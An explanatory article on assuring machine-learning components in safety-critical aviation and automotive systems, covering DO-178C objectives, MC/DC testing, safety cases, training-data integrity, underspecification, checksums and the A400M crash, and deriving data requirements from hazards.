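# Data integrity and the assurance of machine-learning components in mission-critical systems

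## How critical software is assured, and what a learned component is

Data integrity, in the assurance of machine learning, concerns whether engineers are right to rely on the data used to develop a trained component. It matters most in aircraft, cars, medical devices and weapons, where a component trained on faulty data carries the fault into service. Assurance means confidence, justified by evidence, that a system meets its requirements. Engineers have assured ordinary software for more than forty years, and the methods they now try on machine learning mostly start from that practice.

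A learned component is a part of a system that gets its behaviour from training on data, together with the data processing it needs to run. A car's pedestrian detector is a typical example, because it is trained to recognise pedestrians and no programmer specifies what they look like.

A system is mission-critical if its failure stops an essential operation, and it is also safety-critical if failure can injure or kill. A weather satellite's camera is only mission-critical, because its failure ends the mission without hurting anyone, while an airliner's flight control computer is both. Most published assurance work and the standards described below concern safety-critical systems. Engineers whose system is only mission-critical can use the same methods, but they have to decide for themselves how serious the loss of a mission is.

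### From a hazard to an assurance level

Before anyone writes code, engineers carry out a hazard analysis, in which they list the ways a system could cause harm and look for the causes of each. They then estimate the risk, which combines how often a harm occurs with how severe it is, and add safeguards until the remaining risk, which is never zero, falls below a tolerable level. The US National Academies note in *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) that this level depends on context, so the same aircraft may face different limits in commercial and military use.

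Civil aviation has put numbers on the idea. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires makers of large aeroplanes to classify each failure by its effects, and the worse the effect, the rarer the failure must be. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) contains these limits:

| Severity | Typical effect | Average probability allowed per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
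| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | About 1 in a billion |

For a catastrophic failure the number alone is not enough. The manufacturer must also show that no single failure can bring it about.

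Probabilities like these suit parts that wear out, because a manufacturer can measure how often a pump or a relay fails. Software fails because somebody made a mistake in the requirements, the design or the code. *Efficient verification through the DO-178C life cycle*, a handbook from the testing-tool vendor Rapita Systems, points out that there is no agreed way to calculate a failure rate for such mistakes. Testing every possible state would be enough to assure a simple device, but the FAA accepts that this may be impossible or impractical for complex and integrated systems. It therefore allows manufacturers to use development assurance, which means planned activities that find and correct errors during development, with more rigour where a malfunction would be more severe.

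An assurance level grades the rigour required of a developer. In aviation, the design assurance level (DAL) runs from A, for software that could contribute to a catastrophic failure, down to E, for software with no effect on safety. Industrial standards use safety integrity levels, from SIL 1 to SIL 4, with 4 the strictest. The National Academies suggest that traffic lights might need SIL 1 and fly-by-wire flight controls SIL 4. Carmakers use the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which runs from A to D with D the strictest, the reverse of the aviation order. For software, all of these grades determine how much evidence the developer must produce, and none is a measured failure rate.

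### One small function through the V-model

Engineers often draw the development of a critical system as a letter V. The left arm runs from the system's requirements down through more detailed descriptions to the code. The right arm runs back up through stages of testing, each of which checks the software against the description at the same height on the left. The aim is to catch errors early, because a mistake in a requirement costs far more to fix once the code exists.

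NASA's *Multi-condition Software Requirements*, a page in the agency's software engineering handbook, contains a function small enough to follow all the way down. It decides whether a vehicle should start its abort sequence. NASA gives only the code, but requirements such as these could stand above it:

- System requirement: the vehicle shall abort if it leaves its planned course or if the ground orders an abort.
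- High-level software requirement: the software shall start the abort sequence if the vehicle is off course, or if it has received an abort command that passes a validity check.
- Low-level software requirement: `check_abort` shall call `abort()` if `off_course` is true, or if `abort_commanded` and `valid_abort_command` are both true. Otherwise it shall do nothing.
- Code: `if (off_course OR (abort_commanded AND valid_abort_command))`, followed by the call.

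The validity check appears in the software requirements but not in the system requirement. Engineers call such an addition a derived requirement, and aviation developers must report it to the people who carry out the safety assessment because it could introduce a new hazard. This check, for example, would do so if it wrongly rejected a genuine command.

On the way back up, unit tests check the function against its low-level requirement, integration tests check the assembled software against the high-level requirements, and system tests check the vehicle, or a simulation of it, against the system requirement. Verification means checking that the product meets its specification, while validation means checking that it serves its intended purpose.

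Traceability means recording links between requirements and code in both directions. Every system requirement that software must fulfil is linked to software requirements and then to code, so a reviewer can check that nothing is missing. Rapita Systems explains that all source code must also trace back to a requirement. If a programmer had added a fourth condition to the function, aborting on low battery, it would not trace back to any requirement, and somebody would have to justify it or remove it. Test cases have the same links.

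### What DO-178C requires at its strictest level

DO-178C is the guidance that developers of airborne software in the United States and Europe normally follow. The US standards body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE completed it in 2011, and it is the latest revision of a document first published in 1982. It sets out objectives, activities for meeting them, and descriptions of the evidence that the objectives have been met, according to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*. Rapita Systems counts 71 objectives, 43 of them about verification. The activities are suggestions, and a developer may propose others to the regulator.

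Each level adds objectives to those of the level below. *Explicate ’78*, by the NASA researchers Holloway and Graydon (2018), goes through them in order. At Level D the developer must show that the high-level requirements comply with the system requirements, and that the executable code satisfies those high-level requirements and is compatible with the computer it will run on. Level C adds objectives for low-level requirements and source code, and requires tests that execute every statement. At Level B the tests must also take every decision both ways, and many checks must be independent, meaning that somebody other than the author performs them. Level A requires independence for more checks and adds the most demanding measure of test coverage. Holloway and Graydon found that all the differences between Level A and Level B concern confidence in the evidence.

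Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests have exercised. Developers write the tests from the requirements, without aiming at particular lines, and then look for code that the tests never reached. Such code indicates a missing test, a missing requirement or code that should not be there. The weaker coverage measures miss many errors. For example, two runs of `check_abort`, one with all three conditions true and one with all three false, execute every statement and take the decision both ways, but a version without the validity check would pass both.

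Level A closes that gap with modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), under which the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself while the others stay fixed. Four tests are enough for the abort function:

| Test | `off_course` | `abort_commanded` | `valid_abort_command` | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | false | false | true | No abort |
| 2 | true | false | true | Abort |
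| 3 | false | true | true | Abort |
| 4 | false | true | false | No abort |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in `off_course`, tests 1 and 3 only in `abort_commanded`, and tests 3 and 4 only in `valid_abort_command`. Test 4 exposes the forgotten validity check, because the faulty version would abort. A decision with *n* conditions needs at least *n* + 1 tests of this kind, while testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. For ten conditions, that is at least 11 tests instead of 1,024.

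*A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) states that nobody had been able to define objective test measures of software quality, and that the statistical methods that work for physical devices do not apply to software. Structural coverage is therefore used as one measure of whether testing is complete. The tutorial addresses DO-178B, but the next edition, DO-178C, keeps the coverage objective.

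All this effort secures correctness, which is narrower than safety. The requirements come from a separate safety process. Holloway and Graydon observe that if a requirement would put the software in a dangerous state, a developer who follows DO-178C may still implement it correctly.

Aviation's safety record is also better established than the standards' contribution to it. The National Academies cite a fatality risk for commercial jets in 2022 equivalent to flying every day for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident. But Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, point out how little anybody knows about whether standards for safety-critical software "work", or even what that means. The record is consistent with DO-178C being effective, but it is equally consistent with much of the safety coming from redundancy and experienced engineers.

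### Safety cases

A developer who complies with a standard has a list of satisfied objectives. A safety case, by contrast, is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Its basic parts are claims, evidence, and the argument that connects them.

For the abort function, a claim might be that the vehicle will act on every valid abort command. The evidence would include the test results and code review records. The argument would explain why this evidence supports the claim, for instance because the tests show each condition acting alone and the tested code is the same code used in flight. The case would also state its assumptions, such as that the radio receiver sets `abort_commanded` whenever a command arrives. Critics can then challenge specific parts of the case. If interference can garble a command on its way to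 the vehicle, the claim fails even if all four tests pass. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) explains this structure using the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument, which calls such exceptions rebuttals.

The committee that writes a prescriptive standard decides in advance which objectives are sufficient, but it may not record its reasoning. When Holloway and Graydon reconstructed the assurance case implicit in DO-178C, they repeatedly found no stated reason why a given set of objectives should be sufficient. Committee members had broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary, but agreed much less about why. The lack of stated reasons does little harm while new projects resemble the ones the committee had in mind. It becomes a problem when the technology changes, because an engineer who wants to replace an objective needs to know its purpose.

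The two approaches can be combined by using compliance as evidence in a safety case. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, relies on safety cases throughout. However, the freedom that safety cases allow can also result in poor ones. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* finds many more poor examples than good ones across industry.

### How a component learns from data

Most of the learned components discussed here are built with supervised learning, in which a model learns from inputs paired with correct answers. For a pedestrian detector, engineers collect images from cameras on cars. People then draw a box around each object in each image and name the object. The boxes and names are the labels, and an image with its labels is one example.

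The model is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. During training, a computer runs the model on an image, compares the output with the label and calculates an error score. It then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the score, and repeats this many times over the whole collection. In symbols, training adjusts the parameters θ to make the average of L(f_θ(x), y) small, where x is an image, y its label, f_θ the model and L the error score. When training ends, the engineers normally fix the parameters and install the model, which then produces boxes and names for images that were not in the training collection.

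The labelled examples serve much of the purpose of written requirements, and their faults pass into the model. The National Academies describe several ways this happens. The images may leave out part of the operational design domain, the stated range of conditions in which the component is meant to work. An annotator may misplace or omit a box. The model may also learn a pattern that holds in the data but not outside it. For example, researchers found that a system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background.

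Engineers divide their examples into three sets. They fit the model's parameters on the training set. They use the validation set to tune the model, for example to choose between designs or decide when to stop training. They keep the test set aside to judge the finished model. The sets are kept separate because a model can do well on its training examples by memorising them, and because picking the best of fifty versions on one set of images favours a version that happens to suit those images. A test score is a fair estimate of performance on similar new data only if nobody has used the test set to train or tune the model. Systems engineers use "validation" differently, to mean checking that the finished product serves its purpose.

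### Two senses of data integrity

In the narrow sense, data have integrity if nobody has altered them without authorisation since a known point. Under DO-178C configuration management, for example, even project records under the lighter of the two grades of control must be protected against unauthorised change, according to Rapita Systems. Once a record enters a baseline, a snapshot of the project at one moment, engineers can change it only by issuing a new revision.

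In the broad sense, data integrity also requires that the data accurately represent the world and be fit for the function. Holloway and Graydon's term "data item integrity" is closer to this sense. It means that a project's records are complete, consistent and traceable, among other qualities. They found that every argument in DO-178C depends on this integrity, although the objectives do not require developers to demonstrate all of it.

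A set of street images can have one kind of integrity without the other. Suppose the annotators missed the pedestrians in 200 night-time pictures. A checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents, may confirm that the files are exactly the ones the annotators delivered, so the data have integrity in the narrow sense. They have lacked it in the broad sense from the start, because pedestrians are missing from the labels. An engineer who adds the missing boxes without telling anyone improves the data's integrity in the broad sense but violates it in the narrow sense.

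## Why conventional evidence does not reach a trained model

Most of the evidence DO-178C requires depends on written requirements detailed enough for a programmer to turn into code without guessing. The abort function had such a requirement, which named three conditions and the action to take. Nobody writes one for a learned component, because training sets its parameters. Banks and Ashmore (2019), in *Requirements Assurance in Machine Learning*, argue that the training data take the place of the missing low-level requirements. If they are right, an engineer has to examine the data to judge whether those requirements are sound.

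Banks and Ashmore, who work at the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, exempt the learning algorithm from this argument because developers can write high-level and low-level requirements for it and test it against them, as with any other program. For the trained model, they can write a high-level requirement that states its purpose, but not low-level requirements that describe exactly what it shall do with each input. Banks and Ashmore add that if engineers could describe the exact behaviour, machine learning would arguably be the wrong choice for a safety-related function. The problems that lead engineers to use machine learning are therefore also the ones for which they cannot write low-level requirements.

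### The "4+1" principles of software safety

To find out what is lost, Banks and Ashmore use five principles that Hawkins, Habli and Kelly derived in 2013 from what existing safety standards have in common. The fifth is numbered "4+1" because it concerns how much confidence developers need in the other four.

| Principle | What developers must do | Effect of machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identify safety requirements at system level | None |
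| 2 | Keep the intent of those requirements while breaking them down | Weakened, because nobody can write the exact behaviour as low-level requirements |
| 3 | Show that the implementation satisfies them | Weakened, because verification cannot establish the exact behaviour |
| 4 | Identify and mitigate hazardous behaviour that the software introduces | Weakened, because engineers cannot predict the behaviour well enough to find the hazards |
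| 4+1 | Match the confidence in the software to its contribution to risk | None |

The first principle still holds because it comes before any choice of technology. A car must not hit pedestrians, whatever software detects them. The fourth is harder to apply. In ordinary code, a reviewer can find an unwanted condition because it traces to no requirement, but an image classifier that relies on snow in the background has no corresponding line of code to review.

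Banks and Ashmore's verdict on the last principle seems generous. A developer can decide how much confidence a function needs, but probably cannot reach the highest levels of confidence if principles 2 to 4 are weak. EASA's initial position is consistent with this more cautious reading, since it excludes learned components at the two strictest assurance levels.

One remedy is to contain the model, for example with a conventional monitor that can override it. Banks and Ashmore accept that this may restore some of the principles but warn that it could also cancel the benefit of machine learning. If a simple rule could always detect when the model was wrong, it might make the model unnecessary.

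### Nine areas of confidence in training data

DO-178C reviewers check low-level requirements for seven properties. Banks and Ashmore went through the seven and asked what engineers would need to establish about training data to achieve the same intent. They arrived at nine areas, two of which serve more than one property:

| Property of low-level requirements | Areas of confidence in the training data |
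|---|---|
| Compliant with high-level requirements | Sufficient; address both normal and abnormal conditions |
| Accurate and consistent | Syntactically and semantically correct; self-consistent |
| Compatible with the target computer | Compatible with the target computer |
| Verifiable | Verifiable |
| Conforming to standards | Conforming to standards |
| Traceable | Related to the intent of the high-level requirements |
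| Algorithmically correct | Related to the intent of the high-level requirements; free of bias; syntactically and semantically correct |

The mapping rests on judgement. Banks and Ashmore present the nine areas as a bare minimum and leave out some matters, such as where the data came from and who controlled them.

Their fictional example is a medium-sized unmanned aircraft that lands on unprepared strips. Aircraft normally detect a landing with a weight-sensitive switch on the undercarriage, but such a switch would not work on these strips. The designers therefore feed readings from accelerometers, a laser altimeter and an airspeed sensor into a neural network, a model made of many simple connected calculations. The high-level requirement specifies these inputs and four possible outputs: in the air, on approach, landing and landed. For training data, the engineers record a light aircraft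 landing on various surfaces in various conditions, then use a modelling tool to generate a larger synthetic set from the recordings.

A recording of a real landing is clearly relevant to the intent of the requirement. A synthetic landing is relevant only if the tool that generates it reproduces the aircraft's behaviour, and engineers need to know both the aircraft and the tool well to judge that. The recordings will cover fewer kinds of weather than the aircraft will meet in service, which introduces a bias that the tool can amplify. Whether the data is sufficient depends on the variety of landings as well as their number. If the engineers could not record landings in some conditions, the operator may have to keep the aircraft out of those conditions until somebody collects more data.

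Syntactic correctness concerns the structure and range of the values, and simple software can check it. Semantic correctness concerns their meaning and is harder to check. For synthetic data, engineers have to check that the distribution of values matches the real world. Banks and Ashmore also include tests for data poisoning, the deliberate alteration of training data, under semantic correctness.

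For abnormal conditions, the engineers decide which sensor failures the network should tolerate. Banks and Ashmore think it reasonable to include landings in which the altimeter reads 100 feet while every other sensor indicates a landing, but unreasonable to include cases in which three of four inputs fail at once. Synthetic data are valuable for these conditions because deliberately landing an aircraft with broken sensors is dangerous.

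Their most instructive case concerns self-consistency. In a very smooth landing on a wet surface, the accelerometers may register almost nothing, and stray reflections may make the laser altimeter read high. The inputs then resemble those of an aircraft in flight, but the label is "landing". Both the readings and the label are faithful records, but the four inputs may not contain enough information to separate the two situations. More training would not help, and the engineers may have to add a sensor. Checking the data can therefore expose a fault in the system design, much as reviewing written requirements can.

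Banks and Ashmore treat the other three areas (standards, the target computer and verifiability) as the same as for ordinary software. They add a caveat about verifiability, because engineers may be unable to verify general behaviour directly.

### Why data are not a complete specification

Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, argue that a training set cannot replace a specification. A specification can cover infinitely many cases. For example, "Reduce power if the temperature exceeds 90 degrees" determines what to do at every temperature, including those nobody has tried. A training set is finite and is not guaranteed to represent the inputs the system will meet. The most dangerous situations are often rare, so the set may contain few of them. Training is also not verification, because the training process itself makes the model fit its examples,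 up to the limits of the model and the algorithm.

A little algebra shows how much freedom a finite list leaves. Suppose a function f gives the right answer for n examples with the numerical inputs x₁ to xₙ. Then so does

g(x) = f(x) + c(x − x₁)(x − x₂)…(x − xₙ)

for any value of c, because the added term is zero at every example. Everywhere else, a large c can make g as different from f as anybody likes. The examples cannot show which function the engineers wanted.

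Machine-learning researchers call this problem underspecification, and it can occur even with simple functions. Suppose that in every recorded flight of the unmanned aircraft, height and airspeed are both near zero after landing and both well above zero before it. A model that uses only height and a model that uses only airspeed will both label all the recordings correctly. But if the aircraft is on the ground facing a strong wind and its airspeed sensor reads 30 knots, the first model will label it as landed and the second as flying. Both models would still get a perfect score on a test set taken from the same flights.

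The training data alone does not determine which of these models training produces. Banks and Ashmore write that a model's behaviour depends on the training data combined with the learning algorithm and the structure of the model. Training a neural network also normally starts from random parameter values, so two runs on identical data can produce models that behave differently on new inputs.

The list of nine areas gives a partial answer. A landing with a false altimeter reading of 100 feet would expose the model that relies on height, and one into a strong wind would expose the other. Each added example rules out some wrong models, but no finite number of examples rules out all of them.

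Wrong training data can do as much harm as a wrong low-level requirement, but correct data do not guarantee correct behaviour. Two programmers who follow the requirement for `check_abort` may write different code, but both versions should make the same decision for every combination of inputs, whereas two models trained on the same data may not. Developers therefore need evidence about the finished model as well as its data, and they have to treat the algorithm, the model's structure and the training settings as design decisions that also shape its behaviour.

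### Comparing the evidence item by item

The aviation industry examined the same gap through a joint committee that the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE set up in 2019. The committee's statement of concerns, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), also known as AIR6988 or ER-022, assesses whether existing standards for aerospace software, hardware and systems are compatible with machine learning. It concluded that traditional development assurance is not sufficient on its own, according to Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer's *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*.

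*ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides from the SAE International and EUROCAE committee, describes the gap as a change in who designs the software. Under the existing standards, people design software that other people can understand and audit. In machine learning, a machine produces the low-level design, which people cannot directly understand or trace to the function's purpose. The committee went on to draft a standard, ED-324/ARP6983, to address this.

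The gap is wider for some kinds of evidence than for others:

| Evidence | Ordinary software | Learned component |
|---|---|---|
| Traceability | Links each requirement to particular code | Links requirements to data, and data to a model, but not to individual parameters |
| Review | People read the code and follow its logic | People can read the data and the training code, but cannot follow the parameters |
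| Structural coverage | Exposes code that the tests missed | One or two tests may reach everything |
| Tool qualification | Needed if developers rely on a tool without checking its output | Same rule, now also applied to training software |
| Configuration control | Covers requirements, code, tests and build tools | Must also cover data, labels, training settings and parameters |
| Regression testing | Concentrates on what a change could affect | Has to cover the whole model after retraining |

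**Traceability.** A reviewer of `check_abort` can point to the code that implements the validity check. A neural network may have millions of parameters, and each can contribute a little to many outputs. Developers can still record which data they collected for each requirement, and which data and training run produced each version of the model. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that such records help engineers and auditors find the root cause of an anomaly. But the records do not help anyone find behaviour that nobody asked for, and finding such behaviour is one of the main uses of traceability in ordinary code.

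Salay and Czarnecki tried to measure the loss of conventional evidence under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, which lists 83 software methods. They judged which of its verification and testing methods would still apply under two conditions. They counted highly recommended methods double and averaged the results over the four ASIL grades.

| Condition | Verification methods that still apply | Testing methods that still apply |
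|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the software | 50% | 52% |
| A specification exists, but people cannot interpret the software | 26% | 97% |

Verification suffers more in the second case because methods such as inspections and walkthroughs require a reader who can follow the logic. Salay and Czarnecki argue that if people could read a pedestrian detector, they could spot bad logic even without a specification, because everyone knows what pedestrians look like. A typical neural network for this task lacks both a full specification and a readable form, a combination the two scores do not cover. The scores also count the standard's methods rather than faults found, so they indicate how much of the standard's approach would be lost but do not measure the effect on safety.

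**Structural coverage.** A single artificial neuron is enough to show what goes wrong. Suppose it calculates

s = w₁ × height + w₂ × airspeed + w₃ × vertical acceleration + w₄ × horizontal acceleration + b

and reports a landing if s is greater than zero. The code contains one decision with one condition. Two tests, one on each side of zero, therefore satisfy MC/DC, while `check_abort` needed four. They do so whatever the values of w₁ to w₄ and b, including wrong ones. The logic that a programmer would have written as conditions now sits in five numbers, and structural coverage does not measure numbers. A full network repeats sums like this one many times over, often with the same few lines of code. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test case can achieve 100 per cent coverage.

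**Tool qualification.** If developers of airborne software rely on a tool's output without checking it, they must qualify the tool, which means producing evidence that it works correctly. A compiler often doesn't need to be qualified because developers test the executable code it produces. EASA's guidance, as Bezzecchi and colleagues describe it, applies similar reasoning to training. Developers must identify the training environment, and must qualify it if they want to count its reliability as evidence. The preferred approach is to rely on the environment as little as possible and concentrate on the finished, frozen model. Even perfect qualification would show only that the training software calculates correctly, and a model trained on wrong labels by correct software still learns those labels.

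Configuration control transfers well to trained models, although there is much more to control. A developer who keeps the source code but loses the data cannot show what produced the model. The record has to include the exact data, the labels, the division into training, validation and test sets, the training program and its settings, any random starting values, and the resulting parameters. With all of these, an auditor can confirm that the delivered model came from a known data set and training run. This establishes integrity in the narrow sense, but does not show whether the data were any good.

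In regression testing, engineers repeat tests after a change to find out whether it broke something that used to work. In ordinary software, trace links and code analysis help them identify what the change could affect. Retraining can alter every parameter, so they can't narrow down its effects in the same way. If a team corrects the labels of 200 night-time pictures and retrains its pedestrian detector, the detector's daytime performance may also change.

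A retrained model can match the old one's average score and still fail on different cases. Suppose the old and new detectors each miss 10 of the 1,000 pedestrians in a test set. If the new detector misses a different ten, perhaps all of them children, the overall score will not show it, so engineers have to compare the two versions example by example. They can also rerun a conventional regression suite as often as they like, but a test set that they keep using to choose between retrained models is no longer a fair test.

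### What carries over unchanged

When the aircraft or car is in use, a conventional program runs the trained model. It reads the sensor values, multiplies and adds them using the stored parameters, and delivers the result. Engineers call this inference. A low-level requirement can specify the program completely, for instance by stating that it shall multiply each input by its stored parameter, add the products and compare the sum with zero. Programmers can trace, review and test the code as usual, and check that it finishes in time and fits in memory. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee's draft leaves DO-178C and its hardware counterpart, DO-254, unchanged for this stage.

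The hazard analysis, the system requirements and the tests of the complete vehicle also remain. The committee's slides treat a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified.

Machine learning requires a new check that the installed model still matches the trained one. Engineers usually train a model on powerful computers and then convert it to run on a small embedded one, which may store the parameters with fewer digits. A slight difference in rounding can move a borderline score across zero. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, engineers cannot verify the match at the level of a single software or hardware item and have to assess it in the wider system or software. The inference code can therefore be correct bit for bit even if the model no longer behaves as it did before conversion.

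### Rules for data before machine learning

Conventional assurance has always covered data as well as code. Aircraft navigate with databases of runways, obstacles and radio beacons, and a wrong coordinate can be as dangerous as a wrong instruction in the code. DO-178C has rules for parameter data items, which are files that change what a program does without changing its code. It requires developers to verify that these files are correct and complete.

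Aviation has a separate standard for navigation databases and similar products, DO-200B, which EUROCAE publishes as ED-76A. It covers the processing of aeronautical data from their source to the aircraft. International aviation rules divide such data into three integrity classes: routine, essential and critical. The class depends on how likely a corrupted value is to put the safe continuation of a flight severely at risk. The position of a runway threshold, for instance, is critical. The stricter the class, the more assurance the standard requires of those who process the data. The grading resembles that of software but applies to a piece of information.

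"Integrity" here has the narrow sense given in DO-200A, the previous edition, which defines it as the assurance that a stored data element has not been corrupted or altered since its original entry or latest authorised amendment. A surveyor's mistake that was in the data at original entry therefore does not violate integrity. The standard deals with such mistakes under other headings, such as accuracy.

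The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Data Safety Guidance* (version 4.0, 2026) takes the broad view, defining integrity as data being "correct, true and unaltered". Its glossary also gives the narrow definition from DO-200A. The club is a UK professional network, and its guidance is a voluntary supplement to each industry's standards. Integrity is the first of 24 properties it lists, and the loss of any of them may create a hazard. Others include completeness, timeliness, traceability and fidelity, meaning how well the data match the real thing they describe. Which properties matter, and how much, depends on the use. For example, steering a ship may require a more recent chart than planning a holiday does.

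The guidance applies the "4+1" principles to data. Developers must define data safety requirements that address the data's contribution to hazards, preserve the intent of those requirements through later stages, satisfy them, look for hazards in how the system uses the data, and match their confidence to the risk. The guidance illustrates the fourth principle with a ship's navigation display. The chart data may be entirely correct, but a small underwater hazard disappears from the screen when the officer zooms out.

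Version 4.0 adds a sixth principle, which requires developers to maintain the other five through every change, reuse and new purpose. This matters for machine learning because teams often train one product on data collected for another. The guidance also requires an analysis of missing or hidden data and of unintended behaviour caused by malicious data. Its principles can govern training data with little change, but they do not provide a way to predict how a particular gap or wrong label will alter a trained model, so the problem with Banks and Ashmore's third and fourth principles remains.

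### The A400M crash near Seville

An Airbus A400M military transport aircraft crashed in 2015 because data were missing, although its software apparently did what its designers intended. The new aircraft took off from Seville on 9 May for a test flight before delivery. Minutes later, three of its four engines stopped responding properly. It came down in a field, and four of the six people on board died.

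The missing data were the engines' torque calibration parameters, according to *Spain plane crash may have been due to missing data*, published in The Irish Times the month after the crash. These values are unique to each engine, and without them the engine's computer cannot interpret the information it receives. Spanish military investigators later found that a failed attempt to install engine software on the ground had erased the files for three engines, and that the next installation did not restore them (Hepher, 2017, *Airbus knew of software vulnerability before A400M crash*).

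The crew had no way of knowing, because the design gave no cockpit alert on the ground and the first warning came when the aircraft was 120 metres up. Sources familiar with the inquiry told Hepher that the engine computers, unable to interpret their readings, then froze the power at maximum. They said the pilots reduced thrust to stop climbing, because air traffic controllers had told them to stay at 1,500 feet, and the three engines then locked at idle, leaving only one working.

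Fortune (2015) reported soon afterwards that nobody seemed to have found an inherent problem in the code. The code may have matched its requirements, but the requirements did not adequately cover faults in three engines. The automatic response was meant to keep a fault in one engine from doing more damage, and The Irish Times quoted a person familiar with the project as saying that nobody had imagined it happening to three.

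In October 2014 the engine makers had also warned Airbus and EASA that installation errors could erase engine data and that technicians might receive no alert before take-off. The investigators concluded that the response was insufficient. Airbus maintained that the design did not meet its specifications, which the engine makers denied. Regulators had accepted the late cockpit warning because they thought the failure was unlikely and because the installation procedure included extra checks.

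The engines' data lost integrity in the narrow sense used here, because a failed installation removed required files. Checking the installed files against a list of the required ones before take-off would have revealed the loss.

A trained model depends on its parameter file in much the same way, and the same comparison would protect it against the same accident. But while engineers can measure an engine on a test stand to find out whether its calibration values are right, no measurement gives the right value for an individual parameter of a neural network. Engineers can judge the parameter values only together, by what the model does.

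### What a checksum shows

Someone calculates a file's checksum while the file is in a known state and records it, so that anyone can later recalculate it and compare the two numbers. If they differ, either the file or the recorded number has changed. If they match, the file is very probably the same. A k-bit checksum misses about one in 2ᵏ randomly damaged files, which is about one in 65,536 for a 16-bit checksum.

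Checksums give excellent protection as long as errors are rare. The Data Safety Guidance describes several safety-critical systems that shared a high-speed data connection. Their receivers checked each message with parity bits and a cyclic redundancy check, a common kind of checksum. Then a transmitter failed and filled the connection with random noise. Several times a second, some of the noise passed both checks and looked like a valid message, with potentially lethal results. At 200,000 random messages a second, for example, a 16-bit checksum would let through about three. The checks were strong enough only for the occasional errors the designers had assumed.

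A simple checksum does not protect against deliberate changes, because an attacker can easily alter a file while keeping its checksum the same. A cryptographic hash is a kind of checksum designed to make this infeasible. But an attacker who can replace both the file and the recorded hash can make them match, so the record has to be kept somewhere the attacker cannot reach.

None of these methods can detect an error that was already in the file when the checksum was recorded. The Safety-Critical Systems Club described two such cases in the 2025 edition of its guidance. In 1965 the crewed spacecraft Gemini V landed 80 miles short of its target because its computer had been given the wrong figure for the Earth's rotation. Somebody had assumed that the Earth turns 360 degrees in 24 hours, when it turns nearly a degree more. The computer stored the figure of 360 unchanged and calculated with it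 correctly. In 2007 the co-pilot of LOT Flight 282 entered the aircraft's longitude at London Heathrow as east instead of west. Most of the information on the main flight displays disappeared just after take-off, and the crew had to return using standby instruments. A checksum recorded when either value was entered would have matched throughout the flight.

Finding these errors required comparing the file with something outside it, such as an astronomical table or the position of the airport. For a data set of street images, the outside reference is the street itself, which has usually changed by the time anyone checks. Engineers may have only the picture and a second person's opinion of what it contains. If an attacker alters the labels before anyone records a checksum, the altered labels will pass every later checksum test.

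## From a safety requirement to requirements on the data

Engineers can compare a data set with the outside world only if somebody has written down what the data should contain. That description has to start from the harm the system could cause. A label misplaced by ten pixels hardly matters in a system that counts parked cars but may matter a great deal in one that guides an aircraft to a runway.

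EASA sets out the steps in Issue 2 of its Concept Paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. The paper is early guidance, not law, and applies to systems that assist people or work in a team with them. Objectives DA-02 to DA-09 cover requirements, and DM-01 to DM-06 cover collecting and preparing the data. This section illustrates the steps with a runway detector. The detector and all its figures are invented.

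### From a hazard to a requirement on the component

A camera in the nose of an airliner films each approach, and a neural network looks for the runway in the images. A display uses the result to show the pilots their path. If the network does not find the runway, the display falls back on an estimate that becomes less accurate every second. The hazard is that the pilots follow the estimate without knowing that the network has not found the runway.

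Suppose the safety assessment classes this hazard as major, which limits it to about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour. The designers add a conventional monitor. It warns the pilots if satellite positioning puts the aircraft close to a runway and the camera reports none. (In this example, satellite positioning is good enough for that but not for guiding a landing.) If the monitor fails to warn in at most one such case in ten, and each flight lasts an hour and ends in one approach, the limit for the network is

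(1/100,000) ÷ (1/10) = 1/10,000

The safety requirement is therefore that the detector shall miss a visible runway in at most 1 in 10,000 approaches. The division is valid only if the monitor is no more likely to fail when the network fails than when it works.

So far nothing in the requirement depends on machine learning. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), a method from the University of York, requires engineers to state the safety requirement this way before translating it into requirements on the model. In its example, a car's perception component must identify pedestrians near a crossing, in their correct position, from 50 metres away. The engineers then translate "correct position" into something a model can satisfy, such as a box no more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest one that would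 contain the whole pedestrian. The translated requirements must cover performance and robustness, meaning good performance on inputs that differ somewhat from the training data.

The engineers have to define a miss for the runway detector. Suppose they count an approach as a miss if the runway is visible but the detector has not reported it by the time the aircraft is one nautical mile from the threshold, the start of the landing surface. The camera takes ten images a second, and the aircraft takes about a minute to fly from three miles out to one, so the detector gets about 600 images. If it overlooked the runway in one image out of ten, independently each time, it would almost never miss all 600. But glare that hides the runway in one image usually hides it in the next, so a good score per image does not establish a low miss rate per approach.

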